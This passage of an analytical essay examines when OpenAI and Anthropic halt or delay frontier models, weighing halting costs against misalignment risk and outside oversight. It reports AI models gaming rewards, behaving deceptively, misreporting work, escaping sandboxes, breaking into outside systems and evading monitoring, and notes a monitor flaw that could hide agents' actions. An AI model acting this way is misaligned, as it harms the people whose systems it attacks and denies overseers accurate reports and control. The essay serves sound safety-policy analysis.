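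The cap itself could also be too loose. A risk of 1% a month for 30 months adds up to about a 26% chance of catastrophe. To keep both promises, Gan suggests a plan that puts safety research first and development second, which keeps the risk lower than the cap allows. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

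Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It promised to meet standards that it hadn't yet defined, and later judged that it might be unable to meet them alone. It now relies more on nonbinding public goals. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it pays for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this can evidently get safety work done, but Anthropic chose one that it was moderately confident of reaching, and missing it wouldn't have forced a halt.

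A compromise is to let the developer change the limit only for reasons it specified in advance, as OpenAI's four conditions do for competition. A similar rule for benefits could require the developer to re-estimate $L$ whenever it raised its estimate of $B$. Neither company appears to have adopted such a rule.

### When outsiders check or decide

A promise to pause is worth more when outside evaluators decide whether its conditions are met, because they can weaken the company's incentive to deny that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the company admitted that its model had crossed the threshold only 20% of the time when this meant a halt, so the strict rule reduced the expected loss by just 10. If an independent evaluator announced the crossing 90% of the time, and the company then kept its promise, the strict rule would reduce the expected loss by 45, compared with at most 20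 under the milder rule.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version, or if the Trust asks for a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete report. But they receive it at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

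In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a team from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or rivals. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect things like customer data and details of how models work.

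This is much better than reviewing finished documents, because the evaluators can look for evidence that the company hasn't chosen to show them. METR has already shown some independence. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. But METR can't stop a release, and Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

Amodei wants the law to go further. He proposes that companies assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and that government agencies or licensed organisations test it. A regulator could ban a model that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei also wants to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

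A law that bound every developer would remove most of Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise, because a careful company would no longer fall behind its competitors by halting. Anthropic's policy describes third-party oversight of all the leading developers as probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice. A regulator would also have to choose a threshold for halting, and might be too strict if the public blamed the regulator for disasters but not for benefits that never arrived. The calculations about cancer drugs suggested that regulators can make this mistake.

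A law's effect would depend on how easily the regulator could use its powers. Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record, objects that an earlier draft bill from the company would have overridden many state laws while setting an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. If a regulator must be nearly certain before it can act, its halting threshold is very lax. Zvi notes that Amodei, in his November essay, opposes broadly overriding state laws.

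OpenAI also wants common rules. It says that pausing its own training set it back against competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. In late November, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which regulators or companies could relax as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this requirement.

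It would also need a measure of ability that outsiders could check. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

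## What have developers done when halting was expensive?

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed something at least six times in the second half of 2026. But if usefulness makes developers demand stronger evidence before they halt, we would expect them to keep valuable systems running despite fairly serious warning signs.

| When and who | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | What carried on |
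|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | The breach of Hugging Face and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, products |
| August, Anthropic | Break-ins by its models during tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Other training, products |
| August–September, OpenAI | Tests of Astra's cyber abilities | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, and its release | Several weeks | GPT-5.6 Sol |
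| September, OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Products |
| September, OpenAI | Failed tests of honesty and staying within scope | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though a successor followed in seven weeks | GPT-6 Astra |
| November, Anthropic | No incident | Initial training of its next model, general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | Models already on sale |

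None of these cases involved withdrawing a product that customers were already using. The cost of that kind of halt has risen most clearly, and neither company has yet chosen one.

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI slowed down in August because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

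OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million, at most about three hours of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The delay to research probably cost much more.

Even so, a two-week pause gives up much less of a system's benefit than scrapping it does. If a model would have been ahead of its rivals for 180 days, and the rivals' timetable doesn't change, a two-week delay loses about 8% of the benefit. With $B$ at 10 and $L$ at 100, a pause that settles whether the system is misaligned is worthwhile once the probability of misalignment is above about 0.8%, while scrapping the system is worthwhile only above 9.1%. A developer that would scrap a system only on very strong evidence might still pause it for two weeks,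 so the August pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the only safe option were a long halt.

Some of the costs continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Leike guessed that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but OpenAI's estimate covers training and evaluation, where customers don't see the cost directly.

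OpenAI also changed what happens when its staff are unsure. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A strict threshold makes sense here because pausing one run for a few hours loses very little.

### Pauses that Anthropic announced later

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and AISI reported further unauthorised actions a few days later. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks, it had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models.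 Most of this training had resumed by the end of August with a new program monitoring for escape attempts, but some environments were still waiting for manual review.

Anthropic had probably already begun that pause when it argued publicly that it didn't need to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's 18 August announcement, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic's own pause was compatible with that statement because it covered some training environments, not whole models. But someone who followed only the public argument would have thought training was continuing as usual.

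The same post disclosed two earlier halts. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards, writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it had been creating them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic made these costly decisions before any public incident.

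Anthropic also admitted to the opposite error. Its automated monitors had flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where its models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in), attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree in those simulations.

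The reviewers' mistakes are some of the most direct evidence of how developers miss problems, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers were under pressure to keep training on schedule, were overworked or simply misread the evidence. Its tests of whole models missed problems too. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed.

### Releasing Astra with restrictions

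OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra, citing concerns about the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The planned release date was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

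The evidence that Astra was dangerous was unusually concrete. It found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model had reached its Critical threshold, but that the safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were narrow. At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to the launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations would get the rest of the model immediately, and ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers would get it within days. OpenAI therefore kept most of the commercial benefit while withholding the abilities most useful to criminals. It also accepted some false alarms, and warned customers that the new checks would sometimes block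 legitimate work, even work that didn't appear to involve cybersecurity.

Restricting dangerous abilities does less to protect against a model with bad aims of its own. For that risk, OpenAI relied partly on a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, in which models were given the hardest tasks and could try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack. The tasks were different, and Astra may have realised that AISI's were simulated. Still, an overseer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been much too confident that Astra stays within its limits.

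### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced new monitoring rules, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to Mint, OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert, although staff have only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. That limit applies only to the highest-priority alerts, so it may not have covered this one. Alternatively, someone may have wrongly cleared the alert at first.

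OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had AI agents attack its own research systems during the pause. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October.

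OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a capable agent could find a harder route. Most of the repairs reduce $L$ by limiting what a misaligned agent could reach. They are useful whatever the agent's aims, but they do little to establish what those aims are, and 11 days is a short time to investigate that.

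OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times, so for three weeks the public didn't know training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

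### The cancelled model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, while its training was still paused. The timing was bad for business because Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out. Rai reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor.

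This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a planned product because of its own alignment tests, but the benefit it gave up was limited. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still available, and OpenAI could reuse the base model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1.

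OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work annoys users and could embarrass the company. We would learn more from a model that customers loved but that showed subtle signs of hidden aims, because its developer would have to choose between safety and sales.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more capable than the model OpenAI had restricted in September. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it has a Critical rating for cybersecurity and is OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for speeding up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring, tightened its filters and released the model to paying customers. Neither InfoCity nor Bloomberg reports how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the tests of honesty and scope that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

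### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that a developer will bear a cost without an immediate scare. The company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, postponed full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could afford the delay, but its new shareholders also gave it a reason to hurry.

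During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to safety work and found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The delay shows that Anthropic is willing to wait in order to take precautions, but because no particular system was under suspicion, it doesn't show how much suspicion it would take for Anthropic to halt a system it had already built.

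Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

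UNN also reports that METR found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If so, Anthropic would lose about 7 days of progress by working without any AI for 14 days, and 30 to 45 days of progress by doing so for 60 to 90 days. The real losses would be much smaller because researchers could still use older models. Even the longer wait might therefore be acceptable, unless the newest model is far more helpful than the last.

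### Signs of pressure

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of some new models from months to days. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but Montazerhodjat and Lo's work on drug trials would also lead us to expect shorter testing as the losses from delay grow.

Executives also say there are limits to how far they can slow down. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", the Associated Press reports. His reasons were that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but he didn't say how strong the evidence would have to be.

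OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down alone, so competition doesn't make every halt impossible. But each of their training pauses lasted days or weeks. The claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone is more plausible for a year-long halt, which nobody has tried.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that OpenAI's August pause was a good sign. She thinks pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that market pressure will help determine how long developers wait. It also lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI, though they may have left for reasons unrelated to safety.

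In June, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5, a leading model, offline for nearly three weeks because of a US government order, not because it had decided the model was unsafe. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The government responded by ordering Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The worry was about people misusing the model rather than about misalignment.

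Anthropic argued against the halt by saying that rival models could find the same software flaws, which is an argument about marginal risk. It also said that companies could hardly release any advanced model if they had to withdraw it after every isolated failure of this kind. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of test cases.

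### What a halt reveals about the threshold

These halts show that developers sometimes stop valuable systems, but we can't infer from them how likely misalignment has to seem before a developer halts. If a developer halts a system that it thinks has a 5% chance of being misaligned, its threshold for that kind of halt is below 5%, and if it carries on, its threshold is above 5%. To locate the threshold, we need decisions of both kinds and the probability the developer assigned in each case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their August halts don't include these probabilities.

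Companies rarely publish decisions to continue after a serious warning. Two developers that each announced five halts in a year would therefore look equally careful from outside, even if one had ignored one of six serious warnings and the other had ignored 45 of 50.

Halts and incidents can take months to become public. OpenAI disclosed after the fact, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. Google's Gemini AI broke into three companies' systems in May, and Google disclosed this in September only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

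An increase in halts doesn't show that developers have become stricter, either. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for halting a system from a 5% chance of misalignment to 10%, but a series of break-ins raises its typical estimate of that chance from 4% to 12%. It will start halting systems often, even though it now accepts more risk. A developer that has become stricter could also halt systems less often because they are better aligned.

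### Records that would show more

Developers could keep a log of every serious warning, including those they dismissed. Before deciding how to respond to each one, they would record the estimated probability of misalignment, what they expected to lose by halting and the options they considered. They would later add what they learned about the system. Recording the estimates first would make it harder to justify a decision afterwards by changing $p$, $B$ or $L$.

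OpenAI's 30-minute rule should already produce some of this information, since staff have to either clear each of the most serious alerts or pause the activity. An outside team could re-examine a random sample of the cleared alerts. If OpenAI had cleared 1,000 alerts and the team found that 5 in a sample of 100 were real, OpenAI would probably have missed about 50 in total.

Such a log would also allow a direct test of whether developers are laxer with more useful models. Suppose staff paused 60% of experimental runs with a certain monitoring score, but only 30% of runs with the same score on a model about to go on sale. If that model was no less likely to be misaligned and no less dangerous than the experimental ones, the best explanation would be that the developer had more to lose by halting it. Evaluators with access to internal systems, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could make this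 comparison and publish only the percentages.
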